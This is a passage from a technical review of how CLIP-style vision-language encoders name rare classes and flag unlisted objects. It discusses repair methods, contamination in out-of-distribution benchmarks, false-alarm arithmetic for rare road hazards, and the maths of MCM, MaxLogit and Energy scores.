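*GP-Adapter* (2026) shows that CLIP's image and text embeddings also form separate clusters with a systematic offset, called the modality gap. The offset alone would do little harm to naming, because adding the same vector d to every text embedding adds the same amount, d·x, to every label's score for an image embedding x, so the order of the labels stays the same (if we ignore the rescaling to length one). Errors arise when the mismatch differs from class to class. *BiCLIP* hypothesises that the mismatch is a rotation. A rotation could change the order of the labels, and a learned transformation of the image embeddings could undo it.

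### Changing one side at a time

The simplest experiment is to replace the name with a synonym and keep the same pictures. If accuracy rises, the original name was at least part of the problem. If it does not, the synonym may be just as bad.

Another experiment removes the text and uses the average embedding of a few example pictures as the weights for each class. This gets rid of the modality gap along with the names, but an average of four pictures can be a poor summary of a class.

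The third experiment trains a linear classifier on labelled pictures while keeping the image network's weights frozen. High accuracy shows that the image embeddings separate the classes, so the problem is the names or how well they match the pictures. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the training pictures may be too few or too unlike the test pictures.

*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) uses this method on models trained on two small datasets, CC3M and CC12M. Enlarging the text encoder lowered zero-shot accuracy in some cases, but it did not lower the average accuracy, across 31 test sets, of linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings. The problem was therefore in the text embeddings of the names or in how well they matched the image embeddings.

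Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, measure the value of a class name in pictures. They assume that the image embeddings of a class scatter around a centre with variance σ², and that the embedding of its name misses the same centre with variance τ². Given n example pictures with average embedding x̄ and a name with embedding t, the best estimate of the centre is

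m = (n·x̄ + κ·t) / (n + κ), with κ = σ²/τ²

The name thus counts as κ extra pictures. Accuracy was highest at κ = 4 for CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and at κ = 8 for PE-Core, a newer encoder. Radford and colleagues had similarly found that zero-shot CLIP was about as accurate as a linear classifier trained on four pictures per class. But κ is a ratio, so an encoder with tight clusters and accurate names can have the same κ as one with loose clusters and inaccurate names.

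On 11 test sets, zero-shot CLIP averages 65.1% accuracy, while a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings reaches 78.8% with 16 labelled pictures per class. The image embeddings therefore contain much information that matching against class names doesn't use. With the same number of pictures, a classifier on DINOv3, an image network trained without captions, reaches 86.2%, so CLIP's image embeddings are missing some useful information too. When Bensaid and colleagues appended DINOv3's embeddings to each encoder's own, accuracy with 16 pictures per class rose by 6.5 points for CLIP, 3.3 for SigLIP and 2.4 for SigLIP 2. The image embeddings appear to be less of a problem in newer encoders. These are averages over standard test sets of cars, flowers, textures and so on, and rare classes may behave differently.

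### Commoner names for rare classes

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied rare classes in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* and found that CLIP's accuracy is below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, including the night snake.

They suspected that such classes were rare in the training captions, but a caption may use a different word from the test set, such as "running shoe" or "trainer" for a sneaker. The researchers therefore asked ChatGPT for common names for each class and searched the LAION captions for all of them. They only had to download the text, which for LAION-400M is about 60 gigabytes, compared with about 10 terabytes for the full dataset.

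When the class is the tiger, this search also finds captions that mention "tiger shark" or "Tiger Woods". To remove such captions, the researchers gave a second language model, Llama 2, each caption with a definition of the class and had it judge whether the word had that meaning. They adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the captions that passed were correct in a small sample checked by hand. They cannot say how many relevant captions the search missed, and the search cannot find objects that are in a picture but not in its caption.

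The counts showed the familiar link between frequency and accuracy, except in a set of textures with overlapping labels such as "dotted" and "polka dotted".

Their fix, REAL (retrieval-augmented learning), comes in two versions. REAL-Prompt replaces each class name with its most frequent synonym in the captions. For example, "cash machine" becomes "ATM", which is ten times as frequent. The program first discards any synonym whose text embedding is closer to another class than to its own. ChatGPT had suggested "big cat" as a synonym for "tiger", for instance, but "big cat" is easy to confuse with ImageNet's "tabby cat". Without this filter, accuracy on pet breeds falls from 88.8% to 39.9%.

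REAL-Linear searches the pretraining data for pictures whose captions contain any synonym of the class, ranks them by how well the caption matches the class, and keeps up to 500 per class. It then trains a linear classifier on the embeddings of these pictures and of the class names, and adds the resulting weights to those of REAL-Prompt. Rare and common classes get equal numbers of training pictures where enough are available. Training takes about two minutes for ImageNet.

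Parashar and colleagues also trained a classifier on the retrieved pictures alone, without text. Together, these results roughly indicate whether the picture or the name fails. The table gives accuracy in percent for a small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M.

| Test set | Original names | Commonest synonyms | Pictures only | REAL-Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.9 | 63.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |
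| Flowers | 68.0 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| Birds | 63.8 | 64.0 | 73.1 | 74.0 |
| Aircraft | 16.7 | 18.0 | 33.1 | 29.6 |
| Satellite images | 51.5 | 57.5 | 15.6 | 51.5 |

For flowers, new names bring most of the gain, so the old names were largely the problem. For birds, new names add almost nothing, but the classifier trained only on pictures gains nine points, so the image embeddings separate the birds better than any of the available names can. Pictures double the accuracy on aircraft but still leave two thirds of the answers wrong, which may mean that the image embeddings miss small differences between aircraft models. For satellite images, LAION-400M supplied at most one picture for some classes, and its pictures are much sharper than the test pictures, so the 15.6% accuracy is not evidence of poor embeddings.

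The gains for rare classes are modest. In the least frequent fifth of classes, averaged over nine test sets, accuracy rises from 52.5% to 56.9% with REAL-Prompt and to 56.0% with REAL-Linear. Almost half of REAL-Prompt's gain comes from the satellite image test set, where that fifth contains only two classes. Without that test set, REAL-Prompt gains 2.6 points and REAL-Linear 4.5. On the rare classes of ImageNet, which include the night snake, REAL-Prompt gains 1.0 points and REAL-Linear 3.7.

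### Learning a name from four pictures

If a class lacks a more common synonym and has hardly any pictures in the pretraining data, a user can collect a few pictures and compute a better text embedding from them. *LiteEmbed* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) does this for CLIP with three to five pictures per class.

Their example is anarsa, an Indian sweet. The average similarity between its pictures and its name was only 0.19, and CLIP named none of the pictures correctly. The researchers kept both networks frozen and adjusted only the vector for the placeholder in "a photo of *", until the sentence's embedding was as similar as possible to those of the example pictures. CLIP then named every test picture of anarsa correctly. But when they did the same for malapua, a sweet that looks much like it, accuracy on anarsa dropped to 30%. Both vectors had moved towards what the pictures had in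 common, a round golden-brown object. The new embedding of anarsa had also moved away from other sweets and towards similar-looking savoury snacks.

LiteEmbed adds two terms to prevent this. A language model lists broader terms for the class, such as "dessert", and classes that look similar, such as malapua. CLIP keeps the lookalikes whose names best match the example pictures. The program then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the text embeddings of all these terms. In CLIP, the direction of greatest variation mostly separates broad categories such as cats and buildings, while later directions carry more of the finer differences. LiteEmbed minimises

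L = −avg sim(xᵢ, z) + λ₁ · avg [1 − sim(Pz, Pbⱼ)] + λ₂ · avg sim(Qz, Qfₖ)

Here z is the new text embedding, xᵢ are the example pictures, bⱼ the broader terms and fₖ the lookalikes. P keeps only the broad directions and Q only the fine ones. The first part of the formula pulls z towards the pictures, the second keeps it near its broad category, and the third pushes it away from lookalikes in the fine directions. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two parts.

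The test sets are three public collections and five new ones. For the new ones, the researchers asked a language model for people, outfits, game characters and landmarks that became prominent after 2023, and downloaded 50 pictures of each from a search engine. The table gives accuracy in percent with four example pictures per class. CoOp, the strongest earlier method on average, learns the words around the class name but does not change the name itself.

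| Test set | Classes | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | LiteEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian dishes | 80 | 39.1 | 53.3 | 69.1 |
| Korean celebrities | 50 | 27.9 | 52.6 | 60.6 |
| Game characters | 65 | 23.2 | 56.5 | 68.9 |
| Fashion outfits | 55 | 7.6 | 30.7 | 45.4 |
| TV series | 60 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 35.7 |
| Landmarks | 35 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 74.3 |
| Average of all eight sets | | 23.2 | 44.0 | 58.7 |

The image network is the same in all three columns, so much of CLIP's error on these classes came from the text side. For Indian dishes, accuracy depended on how much better the correct name matched a picture than the other names did. Using only the first term of the formula raised the average similarity between pictures and their correct names from 0.28 to 0.65, but accuracy rose only from 39.1% to 45.3%. With all three terms, the similarity was just 0.39, but accuracy was 69.1%.

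Agarwal and colleagues also tried using the average of the four pictures in place of the name. Accuracy rose by about four points on average over seven test sets, but fell on three of them, including a drop from 39.1% to 26.9% on Indian dishes. LiteEmbed reached 69.1% on the dishes with the same image network, which shows that CLIP's image embeddings can tell them apart and that the low accuracy came from averaging four pictures.

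The exact gains are uncertain because the paper reports zero-shot accuracy on landmarks as 35.6% in one comparison and 45.3% in another, with the same type of network. A language model's list also doesn't establish that the classes were absent from CLIP's training data. Random guessing among 35 landmarks would give about 3%, so CLIP had either seen some of them or could guess from words in their names.

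The new embeddings also work in systems that use CLIP's text network for other tasks. One is YOLO-World, a program that draws boxes around objects named by the user. With the new embeddings, the average overlap between its boxes for dishes and the correct boxes rose from 0.37 to 0.72.

### Class embeddings for road objects

Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, repair a different kind of system, in which an image network passes its output to a language model that answers questions in sentences. LLaVA is one such system, and its image network comes from CLIP. In one example, LLaVA described a bollard in plain view as a traffic light.

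The repair begins with an embedding for every class in the training set. DINOv3 encodes cropped pictures of the object, and CLIP's text network encodes synonyms and descriptions written by a language model, such as "pushchair" and "four-wheeled frame" for a stroller. Rarer classes get more varied descriptions to make up for having fewer pictures. Small trainable networks map both outputs into the language model's vector space, and training pulls pictures and descriptions of the same class together. The class embedding starts as the average of its pictures' vectors and follows that average as training continues.

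These embeddings help the language model in two ways. An added module compares each patch of the image with the class embeddings and mixes in information from the relevant ones. The program also finds the three classes that best match any patch and appends their names to the user's question as a hint. Only the class embeddings and the small added networks need training.

The main test is CODA-LM, a set of questions about unusual road scenes with objects such as strollers and debris. Hu and colleagues trained on 10,727 question-answer pairs and tested on 1,123. A GPT model graded each answer from 1 to 100 by how closely its meaning matched a reference answer, so the scores are not percentages of objects named correctly.

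| Model | Original | With class embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.5 | 72.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.8 | 71.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 65.4 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.9 | 75.4 |

A model whose own weights had been adjusted for this test scored 77.7. The smaller LLaVA's score on barriers, one of the less frequent categories, rose from 39.3 to 68.3, while its score on signs fell slightly. On satellite images, with only 361 training questions, its overall score rose from 20.9 to 33.2.

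Changing only the image patches raised the smaller LLaVA's score on road scenes to 70.2, while using only the hints raised it to 55.8. This suggests that the problem is with the picture rather than the name. However, the patch module also learned from thousands of reference answers, so some of the gain may come from imitating their style. That would also help explain why the stronger models gained less.

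### When nobody knows the class

All these repairs require somebody to know which class to add. REAL needs the name and its synonyms, and REAL-Linear also needs captioned pictures of the object. LiteEmbed needs a name and three to five pictures, and its language model must have learned what the object resembles. Hu and colleagues' method needs labelled examples of every class, and they leave open-ended vocabularies to future work. Their test questions mark the object in the image with a red rectangle, so the model never has to detect it unaided.

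An unanticipated object on the road has no name on the list, and nobody has collected pictures of it. The repairs could even make the error more convincing. Hu and colleagues' method always includes the three best-matching known classes in its hint, so a strange object would come with three wrong names. In their tests, LLaVA's answers matched the hints more often as the number of hints grew, even after additional hints began to make the answers less accurate.

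Still, much of the error in these studies came from the text side, and an object doesn't need a name to have a distinctive image embedding. A detector might therefore flag a picture as unusual without identifying what it shows. If someone then looks at the flagged pictures, four may be enough to add the class with a method like LiteEmbed, though this only helps with later encounters. But if the image network gives the new object the same embedding as an ordinary car, any score computed from that embedding will also be the same, and the detector will accept the object as a car.

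## What do the test scores for flagging unknown objects measure?

Researchers usually test detectors for unlisted objects on existing collections of photographs. One collection supplies the listed objects and others supply the unlisted ones, so a good score shows that the detector can tell these collections apart. It may be little evidence that the detector can flag hazards on a road, which are rare and may be new to the encoder.

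### Building a test from ImageNet

The listed classes are usually the thousand in ImageNet-1k, a subset of ImageNet-21k, which covers about 21,000 WordNet entries. The researcher gives the detector the thousand names, scores the pictures in ImageNet-1k's validation set, and then scores pictures from a collection whose classes are not supposed to be on the list. The researcher then computes AUROC and FPR95 from the two sets of scores.

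Tests traditionally take their unlisted images from four collections, with plants from the website iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and surface patterns from Textures. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses mainly these four. Miyai and colleagues point out that the images are far in meaning from ImageNet's classes, which may make the images easy to reject.

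*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 100 papers and found little agreement on which image collections to use. Some papers used images with obvious artefacts that made them easy to detect, and some earlier ones tuned their detectors on the test images. OpenOOD v1.5 specifies which collections to use for each purpose and supplies common code, which it uses to compare about 40 methods.

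| Purpose | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Listed objects | 45,000 from ImageNet-1k's validation set |
| Near unlisted objects | SSB-hard (49,000 pictures, 980 classes) and NINCO (5,879 pictures, 64 classes) |
| Far unlisted objects | iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O |
| Tuning the detector | 5,000 other ImageNet-1k pictures and 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

Almost everything resembles something on a list of a thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the collections by how hard they were for detectors, calling the harder ones near and the easier ones far. Near scores are therefore lower than far ones, but the sizes of the improvements are informative. The simplest detector, MSP (maximum softmax probability), uses the highest probability in the softmax as its score. With a standard network trained on ImageNet-1k, MSP had an AUROC of 76.0% on the near collections and 85.2% on the far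 ones. ASH, which trims the network's internal signals before computing a score, reached 78.2% and 95.7%, a gain of only 2.2 points on the near collections but 10.5 on the far ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far collections.

SSB-hard comes from *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), which showed that performance depends more on how closely the unlisted classes resemble the listed ones than on how varied they are. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unlisted classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered performance by about 0.6%, roughly a tenth of the drop from choosing classes closer in meaning to the listed ones.

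CLIP shows the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that it beat a comparable ImageNet classifier on far objects but had no clear advantage on near ones. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) reports that CLIP's advantage shrank greatly as the unlisted classes became harder to detect, perhaps because more of them had descriptions like those of listed classes.

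OpenOOD v1.5 also has a version that adds blurred, noisy and artistic pictures of listed objects to the known images. A detector should accept these because they still show listed objects. But MSP's score fell to 60.8% on near objects and 72.3% on far ones, and most other methods lost more than ten points on near objects.

FPR95 figures from OpenOOD v1.5 are not comparable with those in papers on CLIP, because OpenOOD v1.5 treats unlisted pictures as the positives, the reverse of the convention in the CLIP papers.

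### Listed objects among the unknowns

In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random pictures from each of the commonly used collections of unlisted objects for objects that belong to ImageNet-1k's classes, ignoring unclear cases.

| Collection | Pictures containing a listed object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
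| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole class overlaps with the list. For example, Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet-1k has "hay". In other cases a listed object happens to be in the picture, like a zebra in the Textures class "striped".

When a picture of an unlisted object also contains a listed one, a detector can lose marks for correctly recognising the listed object. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photo of a flying fox, which is unlisted, with oranges, which are listed, in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges and accepted the picture, which counted as an error. A weaker network mistook the flying fox for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that it rejected the picture, which counted as a success.

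A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose a share c of the "unlisted" pictures contains listed objects, and the detector scores them like any other listed pictures. At the FPR95 threshold it accepts 95% of them, so

measured FPR95 = (1 − c) · true FPR95 + 0.95 · c

On Places, c is 0.595, so a detector that never accepted an unlisted object would still have a measured FPR95 of 57%. The highest possible AUROC is 1 − c/2, because a picture containing a listed object outscores another such picture only half the time. For SSB-hard, that limit is 79%. SSB-hard is one of the two near collections in OpenOOD v1.5, so a perfect detector would average about 90% across the two. The real limits are less strict, since a listed object in the background usually scores lower than one in the foreground. But contamination probably explains part of the slow progress on near objects.

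When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated pictures from their sample of Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points respectively. The contamination had therefore hidden part of the Mahalanobis detector's advantage over MSP. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were pictures that did contain a listed object.

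They then built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) by checking every picture themselves. A program displayed a network's five best guesses for each picture to help them remember the thousand classes. They rejected anything that matched even one reading of a class name. For example, they left out the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet-1k has a class called "orangutan", although the scientific name attached to it refers only to the Bornean species. On NINCO, many of the detectors they tested did not consistently beat MSP.

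Later researchers have responded differently to these findings. *COSTARR* (2025) avoids a set of ImageNet-21k classes because of an overlap of more than 40%, and mainly uses iNaturalist plants and OpenImage-O instead. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) found a picture that is in both Places and ImageNet. They chose OpenOOD v1.5 to avoid such problems, but it still includes SSB-hard and Textures. The images treated as known also contain errors. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) identified 655 pictures of unlisted objects in ImageNet-1k's validation set.

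### New classes or a new style of picture?

Even with listed objects removed, a test is unfair if the remaining pictures look different for other reasons. A detector may reject iNaturalist's plant pictures because they are close-ups, not because the plants are unlisted. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) tried to remove this clue by taking its unlisted pictures from ImageNet-21k, which used the same collection process as ImageNet-1k.

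They removed the thousand listed classes and all broader and narrower terms, including "frozen dessert", which covers ice cream. They also removed all organisms, because WordNet's entries for them are inconsistent and don't record, for example, that cattle are herbivores. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the listed ones by sight, excluding violas because they look just like violins. They spent another six hours removing mislabelled pictures. This left 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

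The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over 13 networks trained on ImageNet-1k. ViM and Max-Logit are other detectors, and ASH-B is a version of ASH. In the last column, the listed pictures come from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of listed objects.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, with renditions as the listed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
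| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |

ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors tested beats MSP by a full point. Every value in the last column is below 50%, so these detectors usually score a drawing of a listed object as more unusual than a photograph of an unlisted one.

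Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing that would separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. On ImageNet-OOD the results were close to chance, as expected. But the detectors still flagged blurred pictures and accepted noisy ones, so they were responding to the blur and noise themselves.

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the listed objects from existing collections but kept the differences in style, and the Mahalanobis detector's lead over MSP widened. When Yang and colleagues reduced both the listed objects and the style differences, the lead that several newer detectors had over MSP almost disappeared. This suggests that much of the apparent progress had come from recognising the style of a collection, but they tested ordinary classifiers, and detectors that use CLIP may behave differently.

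### Unlisted, but probably seen

Even a clean test uses objects that were probably in CLIP's training data. The classes of SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD come from WordNet, and OpenAI searched for pictures of every WordNet entry when it assembled that data. *OODBench* (2026) argues more generally that researchers can no longer assume that "unknown" classes were absent from training.

This could bias the scores in either direction. If CLIP was trained on many images of cows, it can give a cow an embedding far from those of cars and buses, which makes the cow easy to flag. An object missing from the training data might get an embedding close to that of a familiar object and be mistaken for a car. But it might also match every label badly, which would make it easier to flag than the cow.

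The cleanest test would be to train two encoders on the same data, except with one class removed for one of them, and compare how well each flags that class. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) describes a similar comparison for a different task, grouping pictures of unfamiliar classes. The researchers excluded related ImageNet classes, such as folding chairs and rocking chairs when the unfamiliar class was a desk chair. Excluding them made only a marginal difference, part of which may have come from having less training data overall. The result is mildly reassuring, though it comes from grouping pictures rather than flagging them.

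Removing a class completely is also difficult. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes models trained without concepts such as zebra, umbrella and toothbrush. In the large-scale experiments, the researchers had to filter out "tooth brush" and "volcanic" separately because their image filter sometimes missed pictures of these concepts, and they warn that other traces may remain.

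Another solution is to use things that did not exist, or had no name, when training ended. *Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation* (2025) introduces a set of 2,240 pictures of 64 animal species that scientists discovered after the tested models' training data ended. *Grounding Descriptions in Images informs Zero-Shot Visual Recognition* (2024) uses 1,500 pictures of products launched after 2023, in 27 categories. CLIP named 33.7% of them correctly, far more than the 3.7% expected from guessing, so new products evidently resemble older ones or have informative names. Both sets are used to test naming, but they could also test flagging if the new classes were left off the label list.

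Indirect evidence also suggests that training data affects flagging. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared CLIP models trained on different collections and found that the source of the data affected flagging more than the amount did. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having seen the unlisted classes. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 models recognise 560 concepts and found that later models were not always better.

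### One hazard in 10,000 frames

Suppose a car's camera records a million frames, and 100 of them contain an unlisted hazard. The detector's threshold accepts 95% of the 999,900 ordinary frames, but it also accepts half of the hazard frames, so FPR95 is 50%. The detector then raises 50 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At ten frames per second, the car would have a false alarm every two seconds on average.

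*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula for the share of alarms that are real, called precision:

precision = π·h / (π·h + (1 − π)·a)

Here π is the share of frames with a hazard, h is the share of hazards caught, and a is the share of ordinary frames flagged. In that study, when 1% of images were AI-generated, one detector had a precision of 57% and another had 13%, because the second detector flagged ordinary images 9.4 times as often.

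If the car catches 50 hazards and half its alarms must be real, it can raise at most 50 false alarms. The threshold must then accept 99.995% of ordinary frames instead of 95%. If only one alarm in ten must be real, the car can raise up to 450 false alarms, and the threshold must accept 99.955%.

A threshold this permissive also lets more hazards through, and how many depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that the scores of ordinary frames and of hazards follow normal distributions (bell curves) of the same width.

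| AUROC | FPR95 | Hazards caught out of 100, with 49,995 false alarms | Hazards caught out of 100, with 50 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.8% | 50% | 50 | 1 |
| 99.0% | 5% | 95 | 27 |
| 99.7% | 1.2% | 99 | 50 |

The detector from the example is in the first row. Under the stricter limit on false alarms, it catches one hazard in a hundred, so changing the threshold would not solve the problem. To catch half the hazards with 50 false alarms, a detector needs an AUROC of 99.7%. That is almost twice as many hazards as a detector with an AUROC of 99.0% catches under the same limit. Real scores rarely follow a bell curve this far from the average, so these figures are only a guide.

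Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how rare hazards are. FPR95 sets the threshold so that one ordinary frame in 20 raises an alarm, while AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* warned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other. It also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes the proportions into account, but only those of the test set. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used one unlisted picture for every five listed ones, and in OpenOOD v1.5 the unlisted set SSB-hard alone has more pictures than the listed set.

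The standard tests are also too small to check the threshold a car would need. A detector that wrongly flags 0.005% of ordinary pictures would flag about two of the 45,000 in OpenOOD. Even if it flagged none, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as one in 15,000, or about 67 in a million frames.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a hazard usually stays in view for many frames. A system could raise an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. This would remove isolated false alarms, but not those caused by an odd shadow that also stays in view, and it would delay alarms for real hazards. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for systems that learn by trial and error, shows that a detector can separate normal from abnormal situations well and still raise the alarm too late.

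The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Emergency braking every two seconds would be dangerous, while saving 50,000 frames for later inspection might be manageable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers derive each component's requirements from the whole system's safety requirements. A detector's threshold should come from such an analysis rather than from the conventional 95%.

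The example also assumes that every ordinary frame contains only listed objects. If one frame in 100 contained something unlisted but harmless, such as a plastic bag, a detector that flagged every unlisted object and nothing else would score perfectly on both measures. It would still raise 10,000 needless alarms along with the 100 real ones.

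## Can an encoder flag an unknown object from its known labels alone?

The simplest detectors for unlisted objects reuse the cosine similarities between a picture and each listed label, which an encoder already computes to name the picture. The user doesn't have to supply example pictures or guess what else might turn up. How well these detectors work depends heavily on the list. With CLIP, one such detector wrongly accepts 8% of unlisted pictures when the labels are pet breeds, and 98% when they are types of land in satellite images.

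An image's similarities to the known labels give two kinds of evidence about whether its object is unknown. Match level is the image's similarity to its best label, and sharpness is how much that similarity exceeds the others. A photo of a sofa may have a low match level because it matches "car", "bus" and "bicycle" weakly, or low sharpness because it matches all three about equally.

### From similarities to a score

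MaxLogit, Energy and MCM (maximum concept matching) each turn the similarities s₁, …, sₙ between a picture and the n labels into one score.

MaxLogit = max sₖ

Energy = log( exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ) )

MCM = max exp(sₖ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ))

MaxLogit is the match level. A logit is a network's raw score for a class, before any softmax. Energy adds up contributions from all the labels, so a picture can score highly by matching many of them fairly well. Both come from work on ordinary classifiers. Ming and colleagues proposed MCM for vision-language encoders. It has the same formula as MSP, but they set the temperature τ to 1 instead of CLIP's value of about 0.01. Papers usually treat MCM and MSP as separate detectors.

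GL-MCM (global-local MCM) adds a local term to MCM. It compares the labels with the whole picture and also with patches, the small squares into which the image network divides the picture. A bicycle in the corner of a street scene may have little effect on the embedding of the whole picture, but a few patches can still match "bicycle" clearly.

All these scores depend on a listed object fitting its own label better than an unlisted object fits any label. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, checked this with CLIP and the thousand ImageNet classes. They reported that a picture of a listed object had an average similarity of 0.51 to its own label and 0.22 to the most similar wrong label. The direction of this difference is more trustworthy than its size, because the raw similarities that others report for CLIP are mostly below 0.35. The highest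 similarity to any label was also generally greater for ImageNet pictures than for pictures of plants, scenes and textures, although the ranges overlapped.

### Why MCM does not depend on match level

MCM is a softmax probability, so, like the probabilities for the car photo earlier, it stays the same when every similarity changes by the same amount c. The numerator and the denominator both gain the factor exp(c/τ), which cancels:

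exp((sₖ + c)/τ) / Σ exp((sⱼ + c)/τ) = exp(c/τ)·exp(sₖ/τ) / (exp(c/τ)·Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)) = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The table compares two photos that differ only in match level, for a list of three labels.

| | Photo A | Photo B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities | 0.30, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.12, 0.10 |
| MCM, τ = 0.01 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
| MCM, τ = 1 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| MaxLogit | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Energy | 1.340 | 1.240 |

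No threshold on MCM can accept photo A and reject photo B. A MaxLogit threshold of 0.25 does so easily.

De la Jara and colleagues also work out what MCM measures at a high temperature. If τ is much larger than the spread of the similarities, which for CLIP is a few tenths at most, then

MCM ≈ 1/n + (max − mean) / (n·τ)

where max is the highest similarity and mean is the average over all labels. At τ = 1, MCM thus ranks pictures almost exactly by max − mean, which is the sharpness. Replacing MCM by this difference changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points in their main tests. The formula also explains why Ming and colleagues got similar results with τ = 1 and τ = 10, since a higher temperature compresses the scores without changing their order.

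The corresponding approximation for Energy is log n + mean + variance/2. For photo A this is 1.0986 + 0.24 + 0.0009, or 1.3395. Because the variance term is tiny, Energy in this form is practically the average similarity to all the labels plus the constant log n. De la Jara and colleagues group Energy with MaxLogit as a measure of level, but the two can behave very differently, because the highest similarity among a thousand labels barely affects the average.

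At a low temperature, the softmax depends mostly on the labels whose similarities are closest to the best label's. Suppose the labels are "song sparrow", "Lincoln's sparrow" and "pelican". A photo of a song sparrow might have similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.16, and a photo of a sofa 0.17, 0.12 and 0.13.

| | Song sparrow | Sofa |
|---|---|---|
| MSP (τ = 0.01) | 0.731 | 0.976 |
| MCM (τ = 1) | 0.350 | 0.343 |
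| MaxLogit | 0.30 | 0.17 |

MSP ranks the sofa above the sparrow because the sparrow's probability is split between two similar species. MCM ranks the sparrow slightly higher, since one similar species hardly affects the average. MaxLogit separates the photos by a wide margin.

### The case for the softmax

Although MCM's softmax discards information that MaxLogit keeps, Ming and colleagues added it to measure how much the best label stands out from the others. They had observed that the highest similarities of listed and unlisted pictures overlap a lot when the list is long. However, a listed picture has a best label that stands out, whereas an unlisted one tends to be about equally similar to all the labels.

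They also proved that, under certain conditions, MCM accepts no more unlisted pictures than MaxLogit does. They assume that an unlisted picture's second-highest similarity, s₂, exceeds the average of the labels below the best one by less than some small number δ. The result then holds for every temperature above

T = λ(n − 1)(m + δ − s₂) / (nλ − 1)

where λ is the threshold for MCM and m the threshold for MaxLogit. For a list of 100 ImageNet classes, with plants as the unlisted pictures, they estimated λ = 0.011, m = 0.26, s₂ = 0.23 and δ = 0.03. This gives T = 0.65, so τ = 1 is high enough.

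The margin is thinner than it looks. With a threshold of 0.0105 instead of 0.011, T would be 1.25 and the proof would no longer cover τ = 1. The temperature is not really the deciding factor either. By the approximation above, nλ − 1 is the sharpness of a listed picture at the threshold, divided by τ. If we insert this into the condition τ > T, the temperature nearly cancels, and what remains is roughly

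sharpness of listed pictures at the threshold > m + δ − s₂

In the example, this is 0.10 > 0.06. The guarantee therefore applies to lists where one label clearly stands out for each picture, and it can fail for other lists.

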